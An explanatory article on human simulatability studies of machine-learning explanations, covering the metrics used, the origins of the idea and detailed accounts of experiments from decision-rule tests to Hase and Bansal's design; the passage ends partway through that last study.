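# Human simulatability studies of model explanations: designs, costs and limits

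## What a simulatability study measures and where the idea came from

A simulatability study tests explanations of machine-learning models. Researchers show people how a model has behaved, give them an explanation of that behaviour, and ask them to predict the model's outputs on other inputs. If people predict better with the explanation than without it, the explanation carried usable information about the model. The method belongs to interpretability research, which aims to make models understandable to people. Researchers have applied it to models ranging from short formulas to language models.

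One trial from Hase and Bansal (2020), *Evaluating Explainable AI*, shows the parts of a simulatability study. The model is a neural network that labels excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The participant reads "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" and learns that the model labelled it positive. The participant then reads an altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and predicts its label. Without an explanation, three of six answers were right. In the next round, some participants saw a list of influential words, in which "funny" and "moment" counted towards a positive label and "sucks" counted weakly against it. Others saw a known review that the model treated as similar, a lukewarm one that called another film perfectly acceptable. The altered version kept the funny moment and replaced one complaint with another, so both explanations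 suggested that the label would stay the same. It did, and five of six answers were right this time, but six answers are far too few to credit either explanation with the improvement.

### The task and the target

The explained model is the model whose outputs participants try to predict. Papers also call it the task model or the reference model. The simulator is whoever or whatever makes the predictions. In the trial above it is a person, but it can also be a second machine-learning model. Simulatability is how well a simulator can predict the explained model's outputs.

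Two forms of the task are common. In forward simulation, the simulator sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output on a changed version of that input. The film-review trial is an example of counterfactual simulation.

In both forms, the right answer is whatever the explained model outputs, whether or not that output is true. Most readers would take "Pretty much sucks" for the start of a bad review, but a participant who gave that answer would have got the trial wrong, because the model classified the review differently. Trials are scored this way because the study measures what people have learned about the model, including its mistakes.

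Anyone who knows the true answers can predict most of an accurate model's outputs without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal's main film-review network labelled about 81% of its test reviews correctly, so a participant who judged every review correctly but knew nothing about the network would score about 81% on a random sample. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the network was right on half of them, which lowers that participant's score to 50%.

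### Three formulas

Simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that match the explained model's output:

$$A = \frac{\text{number of predictions that match the explained model's output}}{\text{number of predictions}}$$

The formula suits models that choose among a few labels. When the output is a number, participants cannot be expected to match it exactly, so researchers can instead record how far each estimate is from the model's output.

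Accuracy alone does not show what the explanation contributed, because people can often predict a fair part of a model's behaviour from the examples or from common sense. Simulatability gain subtracts that part:

$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

The first term is simulation accuracy with the explanation, and the second is accuracy without it. Some studies report only the first. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), for instance, defines "simulation precision" as the share of correct predictions among those changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. Even when this precision is high, people might have predicted just as well without the explanation.

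The gain has a weakness of its own, since it leaves little room for improvement where people already predict well. Normalized gain divides by the room that was left:

$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave this quantity its name, normalized simulatability gain.

Suppose two explanations are each tested on 200 predictions. The first raises people's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, cutting their errors from 80 to 60. The second raises it from 0.90 to 0.925, cutting errors from 20 to 15. The first explanation's raw gain is four times as large, but each explanation removes a quarter of the errors, so the normalized gain is 0.25 in both cases (0.10/0.40 and 0.025/0.10).

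A normalized gain of 1 means that people predicted perfectly with the explanation, 0 means that it made no difference, and a negative value means that it made their predictions worse. The scale is not symmetrical. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the normalized gain is already −1. The measure is also unstable when accuracy without the explanation is high. In the example, two more correct answers out of 200 would move the normalized gain by 0.025 at the lower starting point and by 0.10 at the higher one, so a study with easy items needs many more of them to give a precise estimate. When people predict perfectly without the explanation, the denominator is zero and the normalized gain is undefined. A normalized gain is therefore best read alongside the two accuracies used to calculate it.

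### What participants see

Four kinds of explanation recur in these studies. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The word list in the film-review trial came from LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model to the explained model's behaviour on variations of one input. A rule states a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the explained model will very probably give the same output. A prototype is a known example that the model treats as similar to the input at hand. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer.

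Any of these can spoil a forward test if people see it next to the input for which they must predict the model's output. A LIME display, for example, normally includes the model's predicted probability, so participants can read off the label. This is called label leakage, and it lets people answer correctly without learning how the model works. Experimenters avoid it by showing explanations for some inputs and testing people on others, or by using the counterfactual task.

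### Device models and context-aware systems

The idea that an explanation should help people predict what a system will do is older than its use in machine learning. Psychologists studied it in the early 1980s as a question about mental models, meaning a person's understanding of how a piece of equipment works. They disagreed about whether operators need one, since nearly everyone can use a telephone even though almost nobody knows how the telephone network operates.

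Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested this in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1984. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, for making a light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a description and a diagram of the system behind the panel. They were told that the panel controlled the phasers of the starship Enterprise, and that power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into two accumulators and then to the weapon. Both groups then had identical training in the procedures.

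The group with the device model learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, 28% less than the rote group's 270. Over three later tests, it carried out 80% of the procedures correctly, against 67% for the rote group. Some of the taught procedures contained needless steps. A week later, the model group left these out on 48% of the occasions where this was possible, against 16% for the rote group. However, learning the device model took about 1,140 seconds and saved only about 760 seconds of training, so total learning time was longer with the model than without it.

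In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures unaided while thinking aloud. The five with the device model found their first procedure in an average of 7.4 actions (the minimum was seven). Four of the five without it started on the other procedure and needed 26 actions, though it takes only five. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works is useful only when it lets people infer what to do, and that this knowledge can be quite superficial and still be useful. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras added that the general principles behind a device are not important to its operator.

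These experiments scored people on operating a device, not on predicting outputs, but simulatability studies can use the same design. They can compare a group given an explanation with a group given none, and test performance instead of asking whether the explanation was satisfying. The experiments are also relevant to machine-learning models because they show that an explanation can help people even when it describes the behaviour correctly but the parts falsely. The story mentioned a booster and accumulators, but the panel had neither and was run by a laboratory computer.

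Researchers in human-computer interaction later took up the question for software. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, studied programs that act on what they sense of a user's situation. A why explanation gives the reason for what the system did, and a why-not explanation gives the reason it did not do something else. According to the title, both made the systems easier to understand. The why-not question resembles counterfactual simulation, since both concern what separates one output from another.

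### How "simulatability" got its present meaning

Simulatability originally had a narrower meaning in discussions of interpretability than it has now. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several meanings, three of which concern transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it. It is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once, which for Lipton meant being able to step through every calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time.

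Under this definition, simulatability is a property of the model itself, not of a separate explanation. Lipton didn't specify what counts as "reasonable", but he thought the limits of human cognition limited the ambiguity. He also noted that the definition could refer either to computing a single output or to grasping the whole model. A large decision tree may have thousands of nodes while each prediction follows a short path, so a person might easily compute single outputs without ever grasping the whole tree. He concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because with enough variables or depth, each becomes harder to follow than a small neural network.

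*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this sense, citing Lipton's definition and limiting the depth of its decision trees to satisfy it. Other work has measured simulatability. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people answered multiple-choice questions about the output of mathematical formulas, and the score was their rate of correct answers. The paper states that no specific protocol for such a measurement exists.

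A deep neural network with millions of parameters fails Lipton's test at once, whatever explanation comes with it. To compare explanations of such networks, researchers needed a test that people could pass without doing the model's arithmetic. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, supplied one as part of a scheme with three levels of evaluation:

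- Application-grounded evaluation puts an explanation into real use, for instance with doctors who are making diagnoses, and measures how well they do their work.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. Lay participants can do it, so it costs less and can draw on a larger pool.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. It relies on a computable stand-in for interpretability, such as how few variables a model uses, and so presupposes that someone has already validated the stand-in with people.

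The two simulation tasks belong to the middle level. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a test there that judges how good an explanation is and nothing else. It had to work both for models simple enough to explain themselves and for explanations produced afterwards, and the score could not depend on whether the model's prediction was right. Forward simulation meets these requirements. Their counterfactual task, unlike the one in the film-review trial, was to show people an input, an output and an explanation, and ask what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal instead had the experimenter change the input and the participant predict the result, because this is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. Both versions still go by the same name. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors*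 (2025) describes the original task, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the prediction version, which is now the usual one in studies of language models.

### What the score leaves out

A good score does not show that an explanation matches the process inside the model. Lipton warned early that explanations produced after the fact often do not show how a model works, and that anyone who tunes them to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones. He pointed to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Suppose a college's leadership ratings closely follow applicants' race. An observer who sees the ratings and believes that leadership decides admissions will predict the decisions very well without knowing what drives them.

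Some researchers link simulatability more closely to faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is true to the model. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that simulation tasks can give evidence of both faithfulness and intelligibility. Mayne and colleagues go further and judge faithfulness by whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Much of the disagreement is over what "faithfulness" means. If it concerns the model's behaviour, a prediction test measures it, at least on the kinds of input included in the study. If it concerns the model's mechanism, the test can expose some false explanations but cannot confirm a true one, because two models may agree on every tested input and still compute their answers differently. A poor score is also ambiguous, because the explanation may be wrong about the model, or it may be right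 but too hard for the participants to use.

Simulatability studies also do not show whether people make better decisions with an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim assigned to application-grounded evaluation. Lipton describes a model that estimated a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A doctor who has learned this rule from an explanation can predict that asthma will lower the model's estimate, and would do well in a simulation test. Only a study that records her decisions can show whether she then gives an asthmatic patient less care or sees that the low estimate depends on the extra care.

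## Tests in which people work through a simple model

The oldest simulatability tests need no separate explanation of the model, because participants see the whole model on screen as a decision tree, a list of rules or a short formula. They then work out what it will output for a given case. These tests come closest to Lipton's definition of simulatability, because people carry out the model's steps themselves.

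Imagine a lender's model made of three rules, which apply in order:

1. If the applicant has missed more than two payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has savings above $5,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has been in the same job for less than a year, refuse.

The model approves everyone else. Suppose a participant sees an applicant with one missed payment, $3,000 in savings and eight months in her job. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply but rule 3 does, so the correct answer is "refuse". A counterfactual question might then raise her savings to $6,000. Rule 2 would then apply, so the model would approve the loan however long she had been in her job. Participants can answer both questions by applying the rules, without judging who deserves credit.

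In these tests, participants can see everything they need to work out the right answer, and without the rules they would mostly be guessing. Researchers therefore seldom calculate a simulatability gain. They usually compare two ways of presenting a model, or simpler and more complex versions of it, and record accuracy, response time and often the participant's confidence.

### Tables, trees and rules

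Systems analysts have long used decision tables and decision trees to set out conditional logic for programmers and to check it with users. Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues compared the effectiveness of the two formats in *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (1992). In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues made a similar comparison of four formats for models learned from data. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. A binary tree asks one yes-or-no question at a time. Propositional rules are if-then statements like the lender's. Oblique rules combine several variables in one condition, for example "approve if twice the income plus the savings exceeds $60,000", so the reader has to do arithmetic.

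Huysmans and colleagues had participants solve problems with these formats and recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and in a vote afterwards participants clearly preferred them for ease of use.

The result may not hold for other tasks. Huysmans and colleagues used a credit-scoring problem, whereas the users in Subramanian and colleagues' study worked with games and preferred trees to tables. Comparing whole formats also does not show what causes any difference, because a table and a tree differ in layout, length and how often each condition appears. A designer who cannot use a table therefore learns little about how to improve a tree.

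### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of one format, the decision set. A decision set is a collection of rules in which the reader looks for the rule whose conditions hold. They wrote the rules by hand instead of training a model, which let them control the length and wording.

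The rules were about aliens, to keep prior knowledge out of the answers. In one version the rules gave an alien's food preferences, and in the other they matched medicines to its symptoms. Under one rule, an alien wants dairy or vegetables when the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or when the alien is calm. Each question was about a different alien, and a dictionary on the screen showed which foods counted as grains, vegetables and so on.

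Participants answered three types of question. In simulation questions, they chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules. In verification questions, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one observation would affect whether the recommendation fitted.

Lage and colleagues ran three experiments in each version. The first varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's outcome (2 or 5). The second added one, three or five new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Every participant answered some questions in which each concept had a name and a definition on its own line, and others in which the rules spelled it out in full wherever it occurred. The third varied how often each condition appeared, from two to five times. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people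 for each of the six experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed 367 of the 900 participants and excluded the rest, mainly for failing the practice questions.

New concepts slowed people most, by about six seconds each. An extra rule added about one second and an extra outcome term about two, although these effects were statistically significant in only one of the two versions. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out instead of naming it, possibly because separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time.

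None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. The type of question mattered more. Counterfactual questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and participants got more of them wrong.

Response time is thus a useful measure when nearly everyone can find the right answer. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), a later study of how to lay out rules, used tasks designed to show differences in speed, and its pre-registered hypotheses were that accuracy would not differ substantially. But participants can answer quickly because the display is clear or because they are careless. Lage and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing response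 times only for correct answers. Their participants also rated the slower displays as harder to use, but the agreement between ratings and times is weaker evidence than it seems, because people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

### Counting the steps

Response time is known only after people have taken the test. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, chose a measure that a computer could calculate beforehand. This measure, the operation count, is the number of arithmetic and true-or-false operations a program performs to produce the model's output for one input. They expected people to take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose.

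In a decision tree, the program performs three operations at each branch. It looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end of the tree, and compares the value with a threshold. Slack and colleagues give one example in which the answer lies five levels down and takes 17 operations, and another in which it lies ten levels down and takes 32. Both fit the formula

$$\text{operations} = 3d + 2$$

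where $d$ is the depth of the answer. The count therefore depends on the input, and a very large tree can still have a low count for a case that ends on a short branch.

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 participants through Prolific, another online recruitment service, and analysed the responses of 930. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five inputs. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Participants did this on a worksheet with boxes for the intermediate results. For the network, they used the same kind of worksheet for each node, with one page per layer. After giving the model's yes-or-no output, they predicted what it would be if one input value changed. They could see their earlier calculations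 but had no boxes for new ones.

| Model | Correct on original input | Correct on changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50% on each question. Participants scored 54% on the network with changed inputs, which was not significantly different from guessing. On the original input, the regression was not significantly easier to simulate than the network, perhaps because the two worksheets were so similar.

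Participants took longer as the operation count rose, on both the original and the changed input. Accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees, so the count has not yet been shown to predict mistakes across model types. The regressions and networks covered a narrower range of counts, and some participants may not have understood the worksheets. Such misunderstanding could also help explain why accuracy varied so much here but not with the complexity of the rules in Lage and colleagues' study. Lage and colleagues kept only the people who had passed the practice questions, about 40%, while Slack and colleagues kept 93%.

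### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

Being able to calculate a model's output might help people use the model well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. They pre-registered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

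Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. All of them saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. The model was a linear formula. Its two-feature version was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

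For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The eight-feature version kept these terms and added six more.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. For both the two-feature and the eight-feature model, one group saw the formula (the "clear" condition) and another saw only the predictions (the "black-box" condition). The fifth group had no model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception near the end. Differences between the four model groups therefore came from how the model was presented rather than how good its advice was.

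Participants first went through ten training apartments, for which they saw the model's prediction, guessed the price and then learned the actual price. Twelve new apartments followed. For each one, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The first guess is a forward simulation task, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scored it by its distance from the model's prediction:

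$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m|$$

Here $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_m$ is the participant's guess of it. Comparing the clear and black-box groups shows the effect of seeing the formula, much as a simulatability gain would.

People who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error, as predicted. People who saw the eight-feature formula had the highest, higher even than the groups that saw no formula. This second result was not among the pre-registered hypotheses, but the same pattern appeared in the next experiment. Seeing the formula evidently helps only when people can use it. Few would calculate eight products for every apartment, and the groups without a formula could still learn the model's general behaviour from its predictions.

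#### Following the model and correcting it

Better simulation did not lead people to make better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, participants with the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box, even though in the first experiment they said they were slightly more confident in the model. Following it more closely would have helped participants, because its predictions were more accurate on average than their final estimates.

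The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a large error. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had invented, had three. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued the three-bathroom apartment at about $1.5 million. The clear groups could in principle have noticed the problem because they saw the formula, but they corrected this prediction less than the black-box groups did. For the two-bathroom apartment, the clear and black-box groups moved about equally far from the model's prediction, but the clear groups' estimates were further from the real price. Participants who had no model estimated that price best.

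The second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to match typical American housing. The main results were the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the procedure. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moved:

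$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the first and second estimates. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the formula did not reduce people's ability to correct the errors.

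A pilot for this experiment used a different order, in which participants had already seen the model price earlier apartments when they gave their first estimate for a new one. Those shown the two-feature formula gave estimates closer to the model's prediction before seeing that prediction. They had apparently learned the formula and started using it to price apartments. This counts as success in a test of simulation, but it also suggests how people can come to share a model's mistakes.

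#### Why a visible formula might hide errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The formula may have drawn attention away from the apartment's odd layout, or the simulation task itself may have influenced the price estimates. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price. People who knew the formula guessed a high figure, which may have pulled their own estimate up. People shown a black-box model tended to assume, wrongly, that it would allow for the layout, so they started from a lower guess.

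The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the simulation question. It used only the two-feature model and two unusual apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half the participants saw a warning that the combination was unusual and that they should take this into account. Without the warning, people who saw the formula still corrected the model less than people who did not, so the influence of an earlier simulation guess cannot fully explain the difference. With the warning, corrections were larger and the difference between the clear and black-box groups was no longer significant.

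This fits the idea that the formula distracted people, though the warning also made the task easier by pointing out the problem. For the stranger of the two apartments, the remaining difference was also not clearly zero (p = 0.101). The study tested lay people on one kind of model in one subject area, and doctors or loan officers might do better with a formula in their own field. Even so, it shows that a way of presenting a model can help people predict its output while making them worse at catching its errors.

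### Why these tests are cheap and where they stop

Participants can answer many of these questions quickly. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) includes a user study with questions about four small models, and participants were told to expect one or two minutes per question and about 15 minutes in total. Training is also short. Lage and colleagues gave a tutorial and three practice questions, with three more for people who made a mistake, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used three to ten example apartments.

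Most of the tasks also require no special knowledge, so researchers can recruit ordinary crowd workers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid between $1.00 and $2.50 per person, and Slack and colleagues paid $3.50. Preparation takes little work because the experimenter can write the rules by hand or fit a small formula, and a computer can work out every correct answer. When the subject is invented, such as alien diets, researchers don't need to find participants with a particular background or worry about what they already believe.

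These tests stop saving time as models grow. Slack and colleagues had planned to include data with ten inputs but dropped it after pilot participants took too long. Even with at most five inputs, some people spent more than 30 minutes simulating a network, and participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. The researchers did not test trees or regressions with similar counts because the displays might have been too big, so it is unclear whether the number of steps or the type of model caused these failures.

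The distinction hardly matters for modern networks. A single layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 nodes needs a million multiplications. A person doing one per second would need more than 11 days without a break, and no screen could show all the weights legibly.

Researchers can instead train a small tree or rule set to imitate a large model, and ask people to work through the imitation. The test is as cheap to run as before, but the answers show only how well people can read the imitation. People could score 100% on a tree that often disagrees with the large model, so researchers studying the large model have to score people's predictions against that model's outputs.

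## Predicting a black-box model from explanations of its outputs

To test explanations of a large model, researchers show participants a sample of its outputs, explain some of them, and ask what the model will output for other inputs. Participants could calculate the answer from the lender's three rules, but here they have to generalise from a few cases, and they also draw on what they already know about films, incomes or photographs. A high score may therefore have little to do with the explanation, and the early experiments show several ways this can happen.

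### Three experiments from 2018

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked crowd workers to predict the outputs of two neural networks, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that sorted posts from two online discussion groups, about Christianity and atheism. Workers saw the whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's label. The highlighted words came from LIME, from a method that deletes each word in turn and records how the output changes, or from a method that measures how sensitive the output is to each word. For comparison, some workers saw words highlighted at random.

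Five workers judged each text, at $0.03 per judgement. On film reviews, they guessed the label correctly 52% of the time with random highlights and 80% to 87% of the time with real ones. On the discussion posts, accuracy was 62% with random highlights and 74% to 79% with real ones. Accuracy fell steadily as Nguyen replaced more of the highlighted words with random ones.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tested a new kind of rule against LIME, which the same three researchers had introduced in 2016. Suppose a model labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME may show that "not" counted in favour, and a reader may then expect "not" to count in favour in "not good", where it does the opposite. An anchor instead names a combination of features, such as the presence of both "not" and "bad", that is enough to fix the output almost regardless of the rest of the text. Formally,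 a rule $A$ that holds for an input $x$ is an anchor if

$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ holds for } z\big) \ge \tau$$

where $f$ is the explained model, $z$ is a random variation of $x$, and $\tau$ is a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. When the rule does not hold, it gives no information about the output.

The participants were 26 students with some training in machine learning. They predicted the outputs of two models, one that estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and one that estimated whether a released prisoner would be rearrested. They first looked through ten outputs without explanations and predicted ten random new cases. They then predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Ribeiro and colleagues asked them to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

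| | Income: cases answered | Income: answers correct | Rearrest: cases answered | Rearrest: answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| One LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 97.8% |

Students with anchors were almost always right when they answered, but they answered far fewer cases. With about 13 students per method and ten cases each, the 97.8% for the rearrest model comes from only about 32 answers. Students with anchors were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income model compared with 28.5 for LIME. After a second explanation, LIME did slightly better than anchors on the income model (89.9% vs. 87.4%) and much worse on the rearrest model (72.9% vs. 95.8%).

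The third experiment, reported in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), found no benefit from explanations. It used a visual question answering model, which takes a photograph and a question about it and chooses one of 1,000 possible answers. The model's answers followed patterns that people might learn. For example, when asked about the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it tended to give the most prominent colour in the scene.

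Chandrasekaran and colleagues recruited 280 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each saw one question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Some also received feedback after every training guess. There were three types of explanation. Two were maps showing which parts of the image mattered for the model's answer, and one of these also marked words in the question. The third was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers left out.

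Feedback raised accuracy from 62.66% to 75.75% for predicting success or failure, and from 21.27% to 51.11% for predicting exact answers. Adding an explanation to the feedback made no significant difference in either task. Showing explanations only during training did not help either, nor did showing them only during the test to workers who had received no feedback. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

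### Four faults

The scores in these experiments measure different things, which may be why the results seem to conflict on whether explanations help. Hase and Bansal identified four faults in earlier tests, and the 2018 results show how much each one can matter.

One problem is label leakage. Nguyen's workers saw the explanation on the same text whose label they had to guess, and the highlighted words supported that label. If the highlights in a long, mixed review were "brilliant" and "terrific", a worker could guess "positive" without learning anything that would help with the next review. The improvement over random highlights shows that the highlights point to the network's answer, which is useful to know, but not that workers understood the network better. Most of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' explanations also appeared beside the test item, but leakage raises scores, so it can't explain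 why scores in their study didn't improve. The problem takes other forms in tests with machine simulators. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes language models that bypass the explanation.

Another fault is the lack of a comparison with unexplained examples. People learn from examples alone, as the effect of feedback shows, so a study has to measure how well they predict after seeing the same examples without explanations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave groups the same training with and without explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested students before they saw any explanations, so Hase and Bansal go too far in saying that no earlier study made this comparison. Nguyen's experiment did lack it, because every worker saw highlights of some kind. Even random highlights may distract people, so they are not a substitute for plain text.

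Participants can also succeed by guessing the true label, as Nguyen's results show when split by whether the network was right. For posts from one of the two discussion groups, with ten words highlighted, workers guessed the network's label 66% of the time with random highlights and 65% with highlights from the word-deletion method when the network had classified the posts correctly. When it had classified them wrongly, so that the text itself pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was 51% with random highlights and 75% with highlights from the word-deletion method. Nguyen had deliberately included many of the networks' errors, but a worker who recognised every true label and ignored the highlights would still have scored about 62% on the film reviews and 69% on the posts.

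The fourth fault is to leave skipped items out of the score. Ribeiro and colleagues counted only the cases that students chose to answer, which favours an explanation that applies to few cases. If the students had tossed a coin for every case they skipped, they would have scored about 72% on the income model with one anchor, 66% with one LIME explanation and 54% with none, so anchors would still have led. On the rearrest model, they would have scored about 62% with an anchor, 77% with LIME and 71% with no explanation, so the apparent success of anchors there depends on the option to skip.

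Ribeiro and colleagues offered that option because, they argued, people can hardly claim to understand a model if they are often confident about its behaviour and wrong. Knowing when an explanation does not apply is useful, but it is not the same as predicting more of the model's outputs, and a score that leaves out skipped cases cannot distinguish between the two.

### Hase and Bansal's design

Hase and Bansal tried to correct all four faults in one experiment, with one forward and one counterfactual test. The forward test has four phases:

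1. Participants study 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again.

The simulatability gain is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2. The first two phases provide the comparison with unexplained examples. Explanations appear only with the 16 study examples, never with the inputs to be predicted, which prevents leakage. Participants cannot look back at the examples while predicting.

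The counterfactual test has two rounds. In the first, participants do the task without explanations, but they see each original input's true label and the model's output for it. In the second, they repeat the same items with an explanation of the model's output for the original input.

To stop participants from succeeding by just giving the true label, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that correct positive, correct negative, wrong positive and wrong negative outputs were equally common. In the counterfactual test, the alteration changed the output half the time. Participants knew about this balancing, and a screening test checked that they understood it. They also had to answer every item.

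#### The five explanation methods

The experiment used two datasets. One contained 10,662 excerpts from film reviews. The other held census-type records of 15,682 people, labelled by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and came from the same source as Ribeiro and colleagues' income data. Hase and Bansal trained a neural network on each and compared five methods:

- LIME listed five words or characteristics with their weights, along with a baseline and a total.
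- Anchor gave a rule of the kind described above.
- Decision Boundary showed a similar input that received the opposite label, and the changes that led from one to the other. To find it, a program tried 10,000 variations and kept the one with the fewest changes that flipped the output.
- Prototype showed the closest known example, with up to six features that mattered for the match.
- Composite combined the other four.

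Prototype is different from the rest because it is a classifier itself. It converts an input $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$ and compares it with stored lists for each label. The score for label $c$ is

$$s_c(x) = \max_{p \in P_c} e^{-\lVert g(x) - p \rVert^2}$$

where $P_c$ is the set of stored prototypes for that label. The score is highest when some prototype lies very close to the input, and the model chooses the label with the highest score. It was almost as accurate as the ordinary networks (80.6% against 80.9% on film reviews), but a good result for Prototype is a result about a model built to be explained in this way. Researchers can't simply attach the explanation to a network they already have.

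#### The participants and the results

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person. All had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, a requirement because the explanations involve weights and conditional probabilities. Hase and Bansal excluded three participants and tested ten others a second time with a different dataset and method, which gave 39 tests in total. These produced 2,166 responses, 1,103 in forward tests and 1,063 in counterfactual tests. Each response is an item that someone answered both before and after seeing explanations.

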